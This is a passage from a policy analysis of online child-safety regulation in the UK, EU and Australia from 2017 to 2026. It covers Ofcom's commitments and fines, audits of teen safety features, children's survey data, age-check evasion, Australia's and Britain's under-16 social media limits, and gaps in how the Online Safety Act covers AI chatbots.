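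On 21 May Ofcom (2026) announced that Snap, Meta and Roblox had agreed to new measures against grooming. According to The Record, Roblox would let parents turn off direct chats for children under 16. Meta would hide teenagers' lists of connections on Instagram by default and use AI to look for sexualised conversations between adults and teenagers. Snap's new protections would apply only in the UK. Snap also agreed to introduce highly effective age checks. Reuters' *TikTok, YouTube lag on UK child safety as rivals act, regulator says* (2026) reported that TikTok and YouTube had made no significant new commitments on their recommendation feeds. YouTube had said in March that the regulators should focus on high-risk services that were failing to comply.

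Some of these promises repeat existing expectations. Ofcom's code on illegal content had recommended hiding children's lists of connections since it came into force in March 2025, at least for services with a high risk of grooming. Companies can protect children in other ways instead, but if Meta dropped the change, Ofcom could investigate whether it was meeting its legal duty. In 2009 the European Commission had no such duty to enforce. Meta's promise also sets a date and makes a failure easier to notice.

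Other promises go beyond the law. Five of the six platforms agreed to tell Ofcom when they update their risk assessments before making significant changes. The Act requires the assessment but not the notification, so a platform that stopped notifying Ofcom would not be breaking the law. This promise is much like the pledges of 2009, but today's regulator has more ways to put pressure on a company that breaks it.

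Companies that refuse also face a greater risk than they did in 2009. TikTok was under investigation within two months of Ofcom's report, though over its age checks rather than the feeds it had declined to change. Even so, 5Rights' *Ofcom intervention pushes Snap, Meta and Roblox to commit to child safety* argues that companies will keep doing "just enough" without clearer rules and stronger penalties. The announcement partly supports this view, since large companies adopted measures that a code had recommended for more than a year only after a public demand.

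Ofcom has used a similar arrangement outside children's safety. In May it accepted public commitments from X on illegal hate and terrorist content, and Ofcom (2026) reported in October that X had submitted the first of its quarterly reports. These reports give Ofcom information to check, although X writes them itself.

### Binding commitments and fines in the EU and Australia

The European Commission can make a company's promise enforceable. In April 2024 it opened a case over TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded users with points for watching and liking videos. The Commission was worried about addiction, particularly among children. TikTok offered to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU permanently, and in August, 105 days after opening the case, the Commission made the offer legally binding. If TikTok brought the programme back, the Commission could fine it for breaking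 the commitment without having to prove that the rewards were addictive.

The Commission's harder cases have taken longer. It opened a case against TikTok in February 2024 and provisionally found two years later that features such as endless scrolling and autoplay made the app addictive. In May 2025 it began investigating Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos over their age checks. Its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million on X in December 2025, concerned account verification, advertising records and researchers' access to data, not the rules on children.

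Australia's eSafety Commissioner has fined companies mainly for failing to answer questions. It fined X A$610,500 in October 2023 over its response to questions about child abuse material, and X lost its legal challenges in 2024 and 2025. X had argued that it did not have to answer because the notice was addressed to Twitter, which no longer existed after a merger. In February 2025 eSafety fined Telegram A$957,780 for replying about five months late to questions about terrorist and child abuse material.

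eSafety has also driven a service out of the country. In September 2025 it formally warned a British company whose "nudify" tools had been used to make abusive images of Australian schoolchildren, and the company withdrew from Australia that November. As with the pornography sites that blocked British users, the regulator protected its own public while the service stayed open to everyone else.

Roblox gave eSafety a court-enforceable undertaking in August 2026, but the promises it made to Ofcom in May 2026 were not enforceable in court. eSafety had found through testing that Roblox had not fully kept an earlier promise, so Ofcom would do well to run similar tests with its own accounts.

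### How much the penalties deter

Ofcom's largest fine for missing age checks is £1.35 million, 7.5% of the £18 million it can impose on even the smallest company. Large companies have also paid far less than the maximum, or have yet to pay. Meta's €405 million fine over Instagram was one of the largest ever under the GDPR, but it equalled little more than a day of the company's 2021 revenue of about $118 billion. The maximum was about two weeks' revenue.

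A company's lawyers will also consider how likely a fine is. Suppose a platform with £10 billion in revenue faces a maximum fine of £1 billion. If the lawyers put the chance of a fine in a given year at one in fifty and expect it to be a tenth of the maximum, the expected cost is £2 million a year. A change that reduced teenagers' use of the app by 1% could easily cost more. Companies also consider that an investigation takes up managers' time and can alarm investors. Griffiths told the Lords committee that the regime "brings this into people's eyeline in the executive suites". Raising the chance of a fine would increase the expected cost as much as raising the maximum by the same proportion, and a regulator can raise the chance without a new law.

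The pornography cases offer the best evidence that enforcement changes behaviour. Ofcom investigated 88 services that had ignored the deadline, and nearly three-quarters then complied or left the British market. Few of their owners had paid anything, so the prospect of losing British customers probably mattered more than the fines. About two dozen services neither complied nor left, and Ofcom found that some sites without age checks had become more popular.

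Large platforms cannot ignore a fine in the same way, because they have British assets that Ofcom could seize, so they are more likely to contest the amount. Meta has challenged the rules that Ofcom uses to calculate a company's revenue, and a hearing is listed for October 2026. According to Linklaters, which represents Meta, the company objects to counting revenue from outside the UK and to the wider definition of revenue that applies when Ofcom holds several companies in a group jointly liable. If Meta wins, Ofcom may have to rewrite those rules, and the maximum fine for the largest companies could fall.

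## What companies changed and whether children became safer, 2017 to 2026

Companies made most of their changes to children's accounts without waiting for a fine, and announced them in blog posts and press releases. The most detailed records of those announcements are two studies by Steve Wood, a former deputy commissioner at the ICO. He wrote both for Digital Futures for Children, a research centre that the London School of Economics (LSE) and Kidron's 5Rights Foundation run together. People who helped to create the Children's Code therefore also helped to evaluate it, and they had an interest in finding that it worked, although Wood's second study was far less favourable than his first.

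### 128 changes at four companies

Wood searched the websites of Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap for changes to children's privacy or safety between 2017 and early 2024, and found 128. He sorted them into defaults (63), end-user tools (37), information (21), and support, such as ways to report harm (7). Meta announced 61 changes and Snap 11.

From 2017 to 2020 the companies mostly offered tools, and Wood recorded only 12 new defaults. In 2021 they announced 42 changes, the most in any year, and 25 of them were defaults. Most of those defaults came in the summer and early autumn, around the ICO's deadline of 2 September.

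Companies rarely cited a law as the reason for their changes. Wood found five mentions of legislation in all the announcements. Four were of the Digital Services Act, one was of the EU's audiovisual directive, and none was of the Children's Code. He suspects companies see little benefit in crediting a law when doing so might encourage more laws. He therefore inferred the code's influence from the timing and content of the changes. The inference is convincing for private accounts, which the code specifically asked for. In July 2021 Instagram made new accounts private by default for users under 16, or under 18 in certain countries. The difference in ages also suggests the code's influence, because Meta would have had little reason to vary the age by country if it had acted only on its own view of what teenagers need.

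Wood also wrote to 50 companies to ask what they had changed. Eight replied, and only in part.

### 108 changes on 70 platforms

Wood's second study covered 2024 to 2026 and widened the search to 70 platforms, including games and AI chatbots. According to 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives* (2026), he again relied on press releases, blogs and policy updates, and wrote to the companies. Only five answered, and several large platforms said they lacked the resources to do so. He recorded 108 changes.

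At Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap, tools had overtaken defaults as the largest category. Parental controls were the main kind of tool, as Posos Devrani notes in her comparison of the two studies. The other platforms mostly added defaults, particularly age assurance. Of the 70 platforms, 46 used at least one method of age assurance, most often facial age estimation, followed by photo identification and credit cards. LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026) reports that Wood identified 12 methods in all, and that 11 platforms still relied solely on users stating their own age.

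Many platforms named the Online Safety Act as their reason for introducing age checks, which is much stronger evidence of a law's effect than Wood had for the Children's Code in 2021. But counting age assurance as a default protection is generous, because a face scan protects a 13-year-old only if the service uses the result, for example to make the profile private or keep pornography out of the feed.

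The two totals are not comparable because Wood's first study covered four companies over seven years and his second covered 70 platforms over about two years. The fall from 128 to 108 therefore doesn't show that companies slowed down. The change in the mix at the same four companies is more informative because he used the same categories both times.

### What a count of announcements leaves out

*UK Age-Appropriate Design Code Impact Assessment* gives a separate count, made for the debate over whether US states should copy the British code. Mootz and Blocker, American researchers at the research institute Children and Screens, wrote the report, and the Vermont legislature published it. The table compares the three counts.

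| | Wood's first study | Mootz and Blocker | Wood's second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2017 to early 2024 | May 2018 to September 2023 | 2024 to 2026 |
| Services | Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap | YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat, Instagram, Google Search and Amazon's marketplace | 70 platforms |
| Changes | 128 | 91 | 108 |
| Largest category | Defaults | Safety and well-being | Tools at the four largest companies, defaults elsewhere |
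| Main evidence | Company announcements | Press releases | Company announcements and policies |

Mootz and Blocker attribute all 91 changes to the code, but their method cannot show that the code caused them. Five researchers went through the press releases and recorded changes that brought a service closer to the code's standards. Companies could have planned some of those changes without the code. The period studied begins 11 months before the ICO published a draft, and the examples include Instagram's filter for bullying comments and YouTube's detection of hate speech, which have little to do with data protection. Mootz and Blocker acknowledge that California's 2022 law may have prompted some changes.

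Their method was stricter in other ways. They left out changes that did not affect the UK and trials that companies had clearly dropped. They defended using press releases by assuming that companies under such scrutiny would want to publicise their compliance. Companies probably do, but that also gives them a reason to present a minor change as a major one. The four companies that Wood first studied have published many safety announcements, and *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features* (2025) covers 352 of their press releases and safety posts.

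Counts of announced changes also tend to miss features that companies later withdrew, because they seldom announce withdrawals and none of these researchers could see inside the services to check. Wood cautions that a company with a higher count doesn't necessarily have a safer service, because it may have started from a worse position or announced changes that don't work. He also points out that some children may avoid the new defaults by opening an adult account.

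*Empowered or overwhelmed?* (2026), a report by Parent Zone, a British organisation that advises families, counted 747 safety tools for users and parents on eight platforms, up from 121 on the same platforms in 2023. In between, Parent Zone had begun counting every option in a bundle separately. Its researcher found and activated the tools in three and a half hours in 2026, half the time it had taken in 2023. That is well under half a minute per tool, compared with about three and a half minutes before, so many of the new "tools" were probably single switches on one menu. The number of tools had clearly grown, but perhaps not sixfold. The researcher did not get to test X's parental controls, which require a parent's formal identification and the child's birth certificate. X says that processing can take 60 days.

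To measure what a code did for children, researchers would need to compare them with similar children whom it did not affect. Few such children remain when companies apply a change worldwide, as they often do. Instagram's 2021 age limit might have allowed a comparison. In some countries a new account was private for a 15-year-old but not for a 16-year-old, so researchers with Meta's data could have compared how often strangers contacted each group. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give approved researchers access to data, and Wood has recommended a similar duty in the UK.

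### Testing the features

Researchers can check whether a feature works by opening accounts and testing it themselves, without the company's data, as the European Commission's testers did in 2009. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee turned whistleblower, tested Instagram this way in March 2025. That summer, he and researchers from Cybersecurity for Democracy, a university project, repeated and extended the tests. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) gives the results.

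Meta's website listed 53 safety tools and features for teenagers. The team tested 47 of them with accounts for a teenager, a supervising parent and people trying to contact teenagers. They kept the default settings and tested the accounts at the start and again two weeks later. They rated 30 features as ineffective or no longer available, nine as useful but limited, and eight as working fully. One of the discontinued features, "Take a Break", was still on Meta's list, so anyone counting changes from that list would have included it.

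Meta said the report misrepresented its efforts, according to TribLive. Fairplay and the other charities behind the report were campaigning for stronger laws, so they had a reason to present the results harshly. The university team did not contribute to the section recommending legislation, and Meta or anyone else could repeat the tests using the published method.

The same line of research led to a larger audit of Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. New York University and Northeastern University ran it from December 2025 to June 2026, and i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?* reports that the nonprofit Heat Initiative supported the work. The researchers tested 86 advertised features on whether they worked as the company described and whether a child could realistically find and use them. As Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the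 test, Northeastern research finds* reports, only 35 passed:

- Nine were missing, because the testers followed the company's description and could not make the feature appear.
- Thirty-four were broken, in that they failed to do their job or a child could get round them easily. Twelve of these were also hard to find.
- Eight worked but lay too deep in the settings for most children.

About seven in ten safety features failed on Instagram and Snapchat, and about half failed on TikTok and YouTube. Every anti-bullying feature failed on every platform. Instagram, for instance, advertised a prompt asking users to reconsider hurtful comments, but it did not appear when one test teenager plainly bullied another. Some filters relied on lists of banned words, so misspelled words got through. On TikTok, a teenage account that had searched for eating disorder content received suggestions drawn from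 pro-anorexia communities. The team's summary, the Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing*, also reports that adult accounts on Snapchat could find and message teenagers without restriction.

Instagram's private default for new teenage accounts was one of the successes. Most networks had no such default when the Commission tested them in 2011. Laura Edelson of Northeastern, who led the audit, concluded that "making the default experience the safest one" works very well. The audit supports her view, because 20 of the 51 failures were at least partly due to children being unlikely to find the feature, and children don't have to find a protection that is already on.

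Duffy reports in *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working* that the companies largely disputed the findings. TikTok said its internal review confirmed that its features worked as intended. YouTube said that 84% of parents who had used its supervised accounts agreed that the tools gave them confidence in their child's safety. That figure excludes parents who never used the tools, and a parent's confidence in a filter is weak evidence of what it blocks. The researchers set a demanding pass mark, though, and some features that failed would still protect some children. Companies may also offer different settings in different countries, so the results are not a direct test of compliance with British or European rules.

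### What children report seeing

Ofcom surveyed children in March and April 2025, before the children's safety duties took effect, and again that November and December. The table gives the main results for 11- to 17-year-olds from Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026). Each figure covers a four-week period.

| What children reported | Before the duties | After |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing at least one kind of harmful content from a list | 70% | 73% |
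| Seeing the most harmful kinds, such as pornography or content promoting suicide | 30% | 31% |
| Seeing bullying | 58% | 62% |
| Seeing something inappropriate that left them upset, scared or uncomfortable | 29% | 24% |

Ofcom treats the first two results as unchanged and the rise in bullying as significant. It suggests that the fall in upsetting content may reflect a reduction in the worst material. Companies could have removed a lot of material without lowering the percentage in the first row, because a child who saw one hateful post counts the same as a child who saw 50. But children may also have become more used to what they see, which would reduce the upset without making them safer.

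The second survey took place only four months after the duties began, and Ofcom had no comparison group outside the UK. Services can still be compared with each other because all came under the same law at the same time. Among children who had seen the most harmful kinds of content, the share who named TikTok rose from 35% to 42%, while the share who named YouTube fell from 32% to 25% and the share who named Facebook fell from 30% to 23%. Some companies may have done more than others, or children may have spent more of their time on TikTok.

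Of the children who reported harmful content to a service, 27% were told it would investigate, up from 13%. Only 12% of children who saw harmful content reported it. Children did not use blocking, muting and similar tools more than before, although companies had been adding to them.

The charity Internet Matters also surveyed 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents in September 2025, about two months after the duties took effect. In its report, *The Online Safety Act* (2026), 49% of the children said they had recently experienced harm online. Internet Matters acknowledges that "recently" may have included weeks before the duties applied. The survey also began days after the killing of the American activist Charlie Kirk, which some children in later focus groups had come across in their feeds without looking for it.

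Of the children, 42% thought the internet had become safer for them and 16% thought it had become less safe. Among parents, 39% thought it had become safer and 28% less safe. Internet Matters also found that 68% of children had noticed changes to the services they used. The list of changes included being asked to accept the terms of service again, but campaigners have since cited the 68% as the share who noticed more safety measures.

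Both major reviews of the children's codes after their first year were mixed. In *One year of the Protection of Children Codes*, Lai (2026) cites an Internet Matters survey from April and May 2026, in which 52% of children had experienced at least one harm covered by the Act in the past 12 months and a quarter had encountered the most harmful kinds of content. Harm therefore remains common, but these figures do not show whether it has fallen, because those 12 months began before the codes came into force and Lai gives no comparable figure for an earlier year. She also reports that a third of 9- to 12-year-olds use TikTok and about a quarter use Snapchat, although both have a minimum age of 13. 5Rights Foundation's *UK's Protection of Children Code* describes the change as real but uneven and calls for stronger enforcement.

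On the evidence up to 2026, children in Britain encounter more protections online than they did, but they do not yet report seeing less harmful content. Digital Futures for Children similarly concluded in May that children's safety had "not yet significantly improved", according to 5Rights Foundation's *Regulation is making digital spaces safer for children*.

### Getting past the age checks

Age checks have become more visible. Among 8- to 17-year-olds with a social media profile, Ofcom found that the share who had been asked to prove their age rose from 41% to 51%. Within that group, 43% had faced a check stronger than stating their age by January 2026, up from 25% in July 2025. Face scans accounted for most of the increase. Some services also use age inference, which children would not notice.

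Estimates of how many children get past age checks differ widely. In Internet Matters' survey, 32% of children said they had bypassed a check, 46% thought the checks were easy to bypass, and 17% thought they were difficult to bypass. Ofcom found that 5% of children said they had got round an age gate and 16% said they could.

Much of this gap probably comes from what the researchers counted as a bypass. In Internet Matters' survey, 13% of the children had entered a false birth date, the most common method, and 9% had used someone else's login. Children have entered false birth dates for as long as services have asked for them, and this doesn't work against a face scan. The 32% figure is therefore a poor measure of how well the stronger checks work. Children have ways round those checks too, such as drawing on facial hair or showing the camera a video of another person, but Internet Matters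 does not report separately how many succeeded.

Internet Matters found that 17% of parents had helped their child get past an age check and another 9% had allowed it. These parents said they did so only when they thought the activity was safe. They may have judged a particular game or video reasonably, but the service will then treat the child as older in everything else it offers, so the child could lose a private profile and protection against messages from strangers.

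Children can also avoid a British age check by using a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. Ofcom found that 25% of 11- to 17-year-olds had used one in the previous six months. Of all those asked, 14% gave reasons such as watching films unavailable in the UK, reaching age-restricted content or hiding their identity, and 11% gave no reason. Fewer than a quarter had therefore used a VPN to get past an age check, but the figures don't show the exact share.

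### Moving to other sites

American states offer a better comparison because only some passed age-check laws for pornography sites. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) used Google search data and a method called synthetic control. This method combines data from states without a law to estimate what people in a state with one would have searched for if it had not passed. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest site that complied were down 51%, and searches for a site that did not comply were up 48.1%.

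These percentages are changes in searches for two different sites, so they do not mean that nearly everyone who left the first site went to the second. People who search for a site also don't always visit it. The researchers registered their plan in advance and repeated the analysis with different reasonable choices, so they are less likely to have picked a method to suit the result.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) came closer to measuring the movement itself in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*. They followed the browsing of individual people as laws took effect in 25 states and major sites, including Pornhub, responded by restricting access for everyone there. Out of every 100 hours that people had spent on the top pornography sites:

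- 50 hours remained available at sites that had never restricted access.
- 30 hours continued through VPNs.
- 10 hours moved from sites that restricted access to sites that did not.
- 10 hours stopped.

Half of the viewing was therefore on sites that ignored the law. The restrictions stopped only a fifth of the 50 hours of viewing they affected. The laws would have had more effect if more sites had complied, which is a reason for Ofcom to keep pursuing those that don't.

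These studies measure browsing or searching in general and do not single out children, which limits what they can show about child protection. Adults may have much stronger reasons to get round a block, and the money for a VPN. A 10-year-old who would once have reached a pornography site by accident is unlikely to install a VPN. The laws could therefore prevent a larger share of children's exposure than of adults' viewing, although a determined 16-year-old may behave much as an adult does. A block on everyone in a state also differs from the British system, where an adult who passes the check can keep using the site and has less reason to leave.

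The 10% figure cannot be applied directly to children's design codes. A teenager whose Instagram account starts as private can still talk to friends there, so this default gives them much less reason to leave than being blocked from the service would. A stricter rule on recommendations might drive more teenagers away if they found the resulting feed dull and moved to a service that ignored the rule.

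### Why the largest companies turned to tools

Wood considers the move from defaults to tools a problem because it "shifts responsibility for online safety to the child". Posos Devrani thinks it may dilute the principle behind the Children's Code, and notes that tools are easier for companies to announce than defaults and harder to verify. In the first of two studies, Wood had already noted that few families use parental controls and that the controls are not very effective. They can also intrude on a teenager's independence. In the second study, Wood found little audited evidence about how well the newer tools work or how many people use them.

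Posos Devrani also offers a more innocent explanation: the four largest companies had already put most of their defaults in place. A company can make children's accounts private only once, so its later announcements have to be about something else. Services that came under pressure later are now doing what the largest ones did in 2021, which would explain why changes to defaults are still the most common kind at other companies.

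Meta's Teen Accounts, announced in September 2024, fit this explanation fairly well. Meta placed teenagers in private accounts with its strictest message settings and muted their notifications from 10pm to 7am. Under-16s needed a parent's permission to loosen these protections. Part of the package already existed, since Instagram had been making new accounts private for under-16s since 2021. The balance between defaults and tools also depends partly on how researchers classify settings that a parent controls.

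Posos Devrani's third explanation is the safe harbour in section 49 of the Online Safety Act. The safe harbour may well discourage extra effort, but it doesn't explain the pattern Wood found. Smaller platforms have the same protection but mostly added defaults. The largest companies also preferred tools between 2017 and 2020, before any safe harbour of this kind existed in Britain. They changed course in 2021, when a regulator asked for particular settings by a particular date, which suggests they offer tools when nobody requires anything more specific.

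Companies had already finished the work on private profiles and limits on messages from strangers, but not on recommendations. In Ofcom's second survey, 35% of 11- to 17-year-olds said they had come across harmful content in their personal feed, down only slightly from 37% before the duties began. The feed was the most common route to such content. Companies have adjusted their feeds. In November 2023, for example, YouTube limited repeated recommendations to teenagers of videos that idealise certain body weights. But *Ofcom warns TikTok and YouTube remain unsafe for children* (Shah, 2026) reports that both companies told Ofcom in 2026 that their feeds were already safe for children, which Ofcom disputes.

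Children mostly have to rely on tools to deal with unwanted videos. Ofcom found that 35% of 8- to 17-year-olds had pressed a "not interested" button. Pressing it may improve later recommendations, but a child can do so only after the video has appeared.

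## Minimum ages for social media and rules for AI chatbots, 2024 to 2026

Australian law bars the main social networks from letting under-16s hold an account, so children under 16 there should no longer have a personal feed on them. Lawmakers there and in Britain turned to minimum ages after deciding that safer design was not enough on the services children used most. They also found that some AI chatbots, which many children now use for advice and company, fell outside the design rules.

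### Australia's under-16 rule

In November 2024 the Australian Parliament set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts and gave companies a year to prepare. Since 10 December 2025, platforms have faced penalties of up to A$49.5 million if they fail to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. The rule covers services that have social interaction as a significant purpose and let users interact with each other and post material. It excludes services that exist mainly for messaging or gaming. *Growing up in the online world* (2026), a consultation paper from the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, notes that eSafety, the Australian regulator, has assessed ten platforms as covered and ten others as not covered. A court makes the final decision on whether a platform is covered.

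eSafety leaves the method of checking ages to companies, but a typed birth date does not count. It suggests combining methods, so that a platform might scan a user's face first and ask for photo identification only if the result is unclear. An Australian government trial found that age checks could work privately and effectively. It also found that face scans were least certain for users near the age limit, and younger users often lack the official documents that would settle the matter.

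Meta blocked 1,536,000 accounts between early December 2025 and 30 November 2026, 1,059,000 on Instagram and 477,000 on Facebook, according to GeekRadar's *Meta blocked access to 1.5 million accounts under Australia’s under-16 rule* (2026). About a third were removed in the first round. The total counts accounts that Meta judged to belong to under-16s, so it may include mistakes and may count a child who signed up again more than once. Meta has since strengthened its blocks on repeat sign-ups, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026).

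eSafety's surveys of 10- to 15-year-olds are a better guide to what children did. In November and December 2025, 52.4% had an account on at least one of the restricted platforms. By March and April 2026 the figure was 42.1%, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026). But 81.5% had still used one of those platforms in the previous four weeks, so at least 39% of the children were using them without an account of their own. Some of that is lawful, because the rule covers accounts and not viewing, and a child can watch YouTube without logging in. Others may have borrowed a parent's or sibling's login.

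The fall in accounts may be slightly understated because Meta had begun removing them during the first survey. Experts advising the UK government cautioned that the early Australian studies covered a short period and had little to compare their results with. They also had doubts about how well platforms were complying, according to a summary of their meetings, *Expert Panel for Growing up in the Online World* (2026). eSafety is investigating Meta, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat. Anika Wells, the communications minister, said there were "still far too many kids on social media", Smalley (2026) reports in *Under pressure from Australia, Meta says it has removed 1.5 million under-16*.

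### How the UK chose 16

When the UK government began its consultation in March 2026, no British law set a minimum age for social media. The Online Safety Act required services only to enforce their own limits consistently. At the time, 81% of 10- to 12-year-olds used at least one social media app or site. Ministers asked about a minimum age, night-time curfews, daily time limits and bans on particular features. They also considered raising the age at which children can consent to the use of their data from 13. That would have changed little on its own, because a company can still personalise a child's feed once a parent has agreed.

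The consultation received more than 116,000 responses. On 15 June Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced a ban for under-16s. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported in *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026) that nine in ten parents and two-thirds of young people supported at least some restriction of this kind. Respondents chose to take part, so they may feel more strongly than others. The expert panel had found no clear evidence for any single best age, so the choice of 16 rested more on public support and the Australian precedent than on research.

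The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, lets ministers restrict children's use of social media by regulation, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *UK under-16s social media rules to reach into gaming and AI chatbots*, reports that the Act also requires some restriction for under-16s. After a change of prime minister, Andy Burnham's government kept the plan and laid the regulations before Parliament on 8 December. They take effect on 26 May 2027, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Childhood first* (2026).

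### A test based on features

Ministers had planned to copy the Australian model, but the December regulations depend more on how a service works than on what it is for. They apply where users can see other users' content and the service has either of the following:

- an infinite feed
- persuasive features, such as likes, posts that disappear or recommendation algorithms, together with a prominent way to interact with other users

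| | Australia | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 December 2025 | 26 May 2027 |
| Main test | Whether social interaction is a significant purpose | Whether the service has an infinite feed or persuasive features |
| Age checks | Reasonable steps, with a choice of methods | Highly effective age checks |
| Use without an account | Allowed | Allowed, but further regulations will restrict harmful features |
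| List of services | eSafety has assessed some, and courts decide disputes | Ofcom will publish a list in May 2027 |

The government expects the UK list to include YouTube, X, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, Threads, Twitch, Discord and Pinterest. Messaging apps, music services and educational platforms stay open to children. Many adults will not face a new check, because an account that is more than 16 years old or linked to a credit card can serve as evidence of age, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026).

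Under the British test, a company can in principle escape the age limit by redesigning its service. A photo-sharing app that replaced its endless feed with pages and dropped likes, stories and recommendations would meet neither condition. Instagram is very unlikely to do this, but a small company might if it wanted 14-year-old customers. The second condition is uncertain because "persuasive" and "prominent" both call for judgement, so a new service may not know whether it is covered until Ofcom decides. Australia's rule gives companies less reason to redesign, because it covers an app that exists for social interaction even without these features.

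### Features that stay off unless industry shows they are safe

The government has promised a second set of regulations by May 2027. These would restrict livestreaming and contact with strangers for under-16s on every service with these features, including games. A company could keep such a feature only if it persuaded the government that children could use it safely.

This reverses the usual burden of proof. At present, Ofcom tends not to recommend a remedy when the evidence about it is thin, but under the planned rule, thin evidence would count against the company. Suppose a game lets players talk by voice to whoever the system matches them with. Today its maker has to assess the risk of grooming and take measures that match that risk. From 2027, it would have to turn voice chat off for a 13-year-old unless it could show, for example, that moderation caught adults who tried to befriend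 children.

Some members of the expert panel had argued for this approach, comparing it to product safety rules. It also gives companies a reason to release data, which the panel complained it could not get. Its effect depends heavily on the standard of proof, which the government has not published. A strict standard may require studies that only large companies can afford, while a loose one may be met with a well-written policy document. Ministers, who face more political pressure than Ofcom does, would apparently have the final say.

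For 16- and 17-year-olds, the second set of regulations would switch off autoplay and impose an overnight curfew by default, though teenagers could lift either. The government also wants to stop companies from offering infinite feeds to people without accounts. Judging by the Australian evidence, this restriction matters about as much as the age limit.

### Age limits or design duties

An age limit is easy to explain to a child and easier to enforce than a duty to be proportionate. It also helps parents who find it hard to say no on their own. More than 180,000 families have signed a pact to delay smartphones until at least 14 and social media until 16, because a child whose friends are all on Instagram misses out by staying off it. Supporters of age limits can also point to the limited results of the design rules. A House of Lords committee heard in November that Ofcom had found no significant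 change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the duties began, according to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026).

The strongest doubts come from organisations that want stricter rules for platforms. The NSPCC, the Molly Rose Foundation and the Internet Watch Foundation warned that a ban could push children towards riskier sites, leave them unprepared for social media at 16, and make children who broke it less willing to ask an adult for help. The panel found very little direct evidence on the effects of sudden access at 16 and called that concern speculative. The concern about riskier sites is better supported, given how much viewing moved elsewhere when American states restricted pornography sites.

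Research on harm does not settle the matter either. A 2025 government-commissioned review led by Amy Orben found little high-quality evidence on whether social media causes poor mental health, though it found associations. Teenagers also report benefits, such as friendship (65%) and information about problems they may have (59%). Design changes can reduce use without removing these benefits. In a Danish study of 269 teenagers, a six-second pause before an app opened and a question about how long they planned to stay cut use by 31% to 36%. It is unclear whether they felt better as a result.

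An age limit can cause some children to lose the private profile they would otherwise get by default. Before Australia's age limit, a 14-year-old who gave her real age on Instagram got an account that strangers could not see. Now she can keep an account only by passing as older. If she passes as 17 she may still get a private profile, but if she passes as an adult she loses it. The defaults remain important because 42% of Australian 10- to 15-year-olds still have accounts, although a ban that worked perfectly would protect these children better than any default setting, since they would have no profiles to find. A company that assumes it has no users under 16 has less reason to maintain the defaults.

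Age limits and design duties work better together than separately. The British plan combines them more fully than the original Australian rule did, but it will work only if age checks can tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old, which is where they are least reliable.

### Why some chatbots fall outside the Online Safety Act

Eight in ten UK children now use AI chatbots, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). In earlier research by Internet Matters, 23% of children who used chatbots had asked them for advice, and 12% said they had no one else to talk to.

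The Online Safety Act covers search engines, pornography and services where users share content. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that a chatbot therefore falls outside the Act if users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot produce pornography. A company that runs such a chatbot has no duty under the Act to consider what the chatbot might tell a depressed 13-year-old.

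The Act does deal with AI in other settings. If someone posts an AI-generated image on a social network, the network must treat it like any other post. Smith's *Does the UK Online Safety Act regulate AI?* points out that a bot can even count as a user, but only if the network does not control it. That leaves doubt about chatbots that networks build into their own apps. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* questions whether these chatbots' replies are regulated content.

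Ofcom opened an investigation into X over sexualised images made with Grok. In early February 2026 it decided not to investigate xAI, Grok's developer, over the standalone Grok app, according to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow. The Online Safety Act therefore applied to Grok on X but not to the standalone app.

### The UK's response in 2026

Starmer announced on 16 February that the government would close the gap, and ministers added a clause to the Crime and Policing Bill, which became law on 29 April. According to the *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), the clause lets ministers bring unregulated AI services under the Online Safety Act by regulation and require them to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content. Ministers can also give Ofcom powers over these services similar to those it has over social networks.

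Chatbot makers do not have these duties yet. On 8 December the government opened a consultation on how to use the power, which runs until 26 January 2027, with regulations to follow that year. *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the consultation covers how to close the gap, not whether to. The proposals also cover image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. Providers would have to assess the risk of illegal content and reduce it, or face the Act's existing fines, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026).

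The clause lets ministers amend any provision of the Act for this purpose, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms*. Hanson and Levitt defended this as a way to consult properly and still act fast. Their argument has some force, because the original Act took more than four years to get from White Paper to Royal Assent. But MPs will have less chance to change the details.

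The power is also narrow because it covers only illegal content and crime. Encouraging suicide is illegal, but much of what the Act keeps from children on social networks, such as posts that promote eating disorders, is lawful for adults. The new duties might therefore not cover a chatbot that coached a 14-year-old through an extreme diet, or one that encouraged her to depend on it emotionally, a growing risk of long, humanlike conversations according to the March consultation. The government's June decision addresses part of this gap. As with social media, ministers had no design rule ready and used an age limit, setting a minimum age of 18 for "romantic companion" chatbots and restricting similar functions for under-18s on other chatbots.

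### Which promises of 2024 became law

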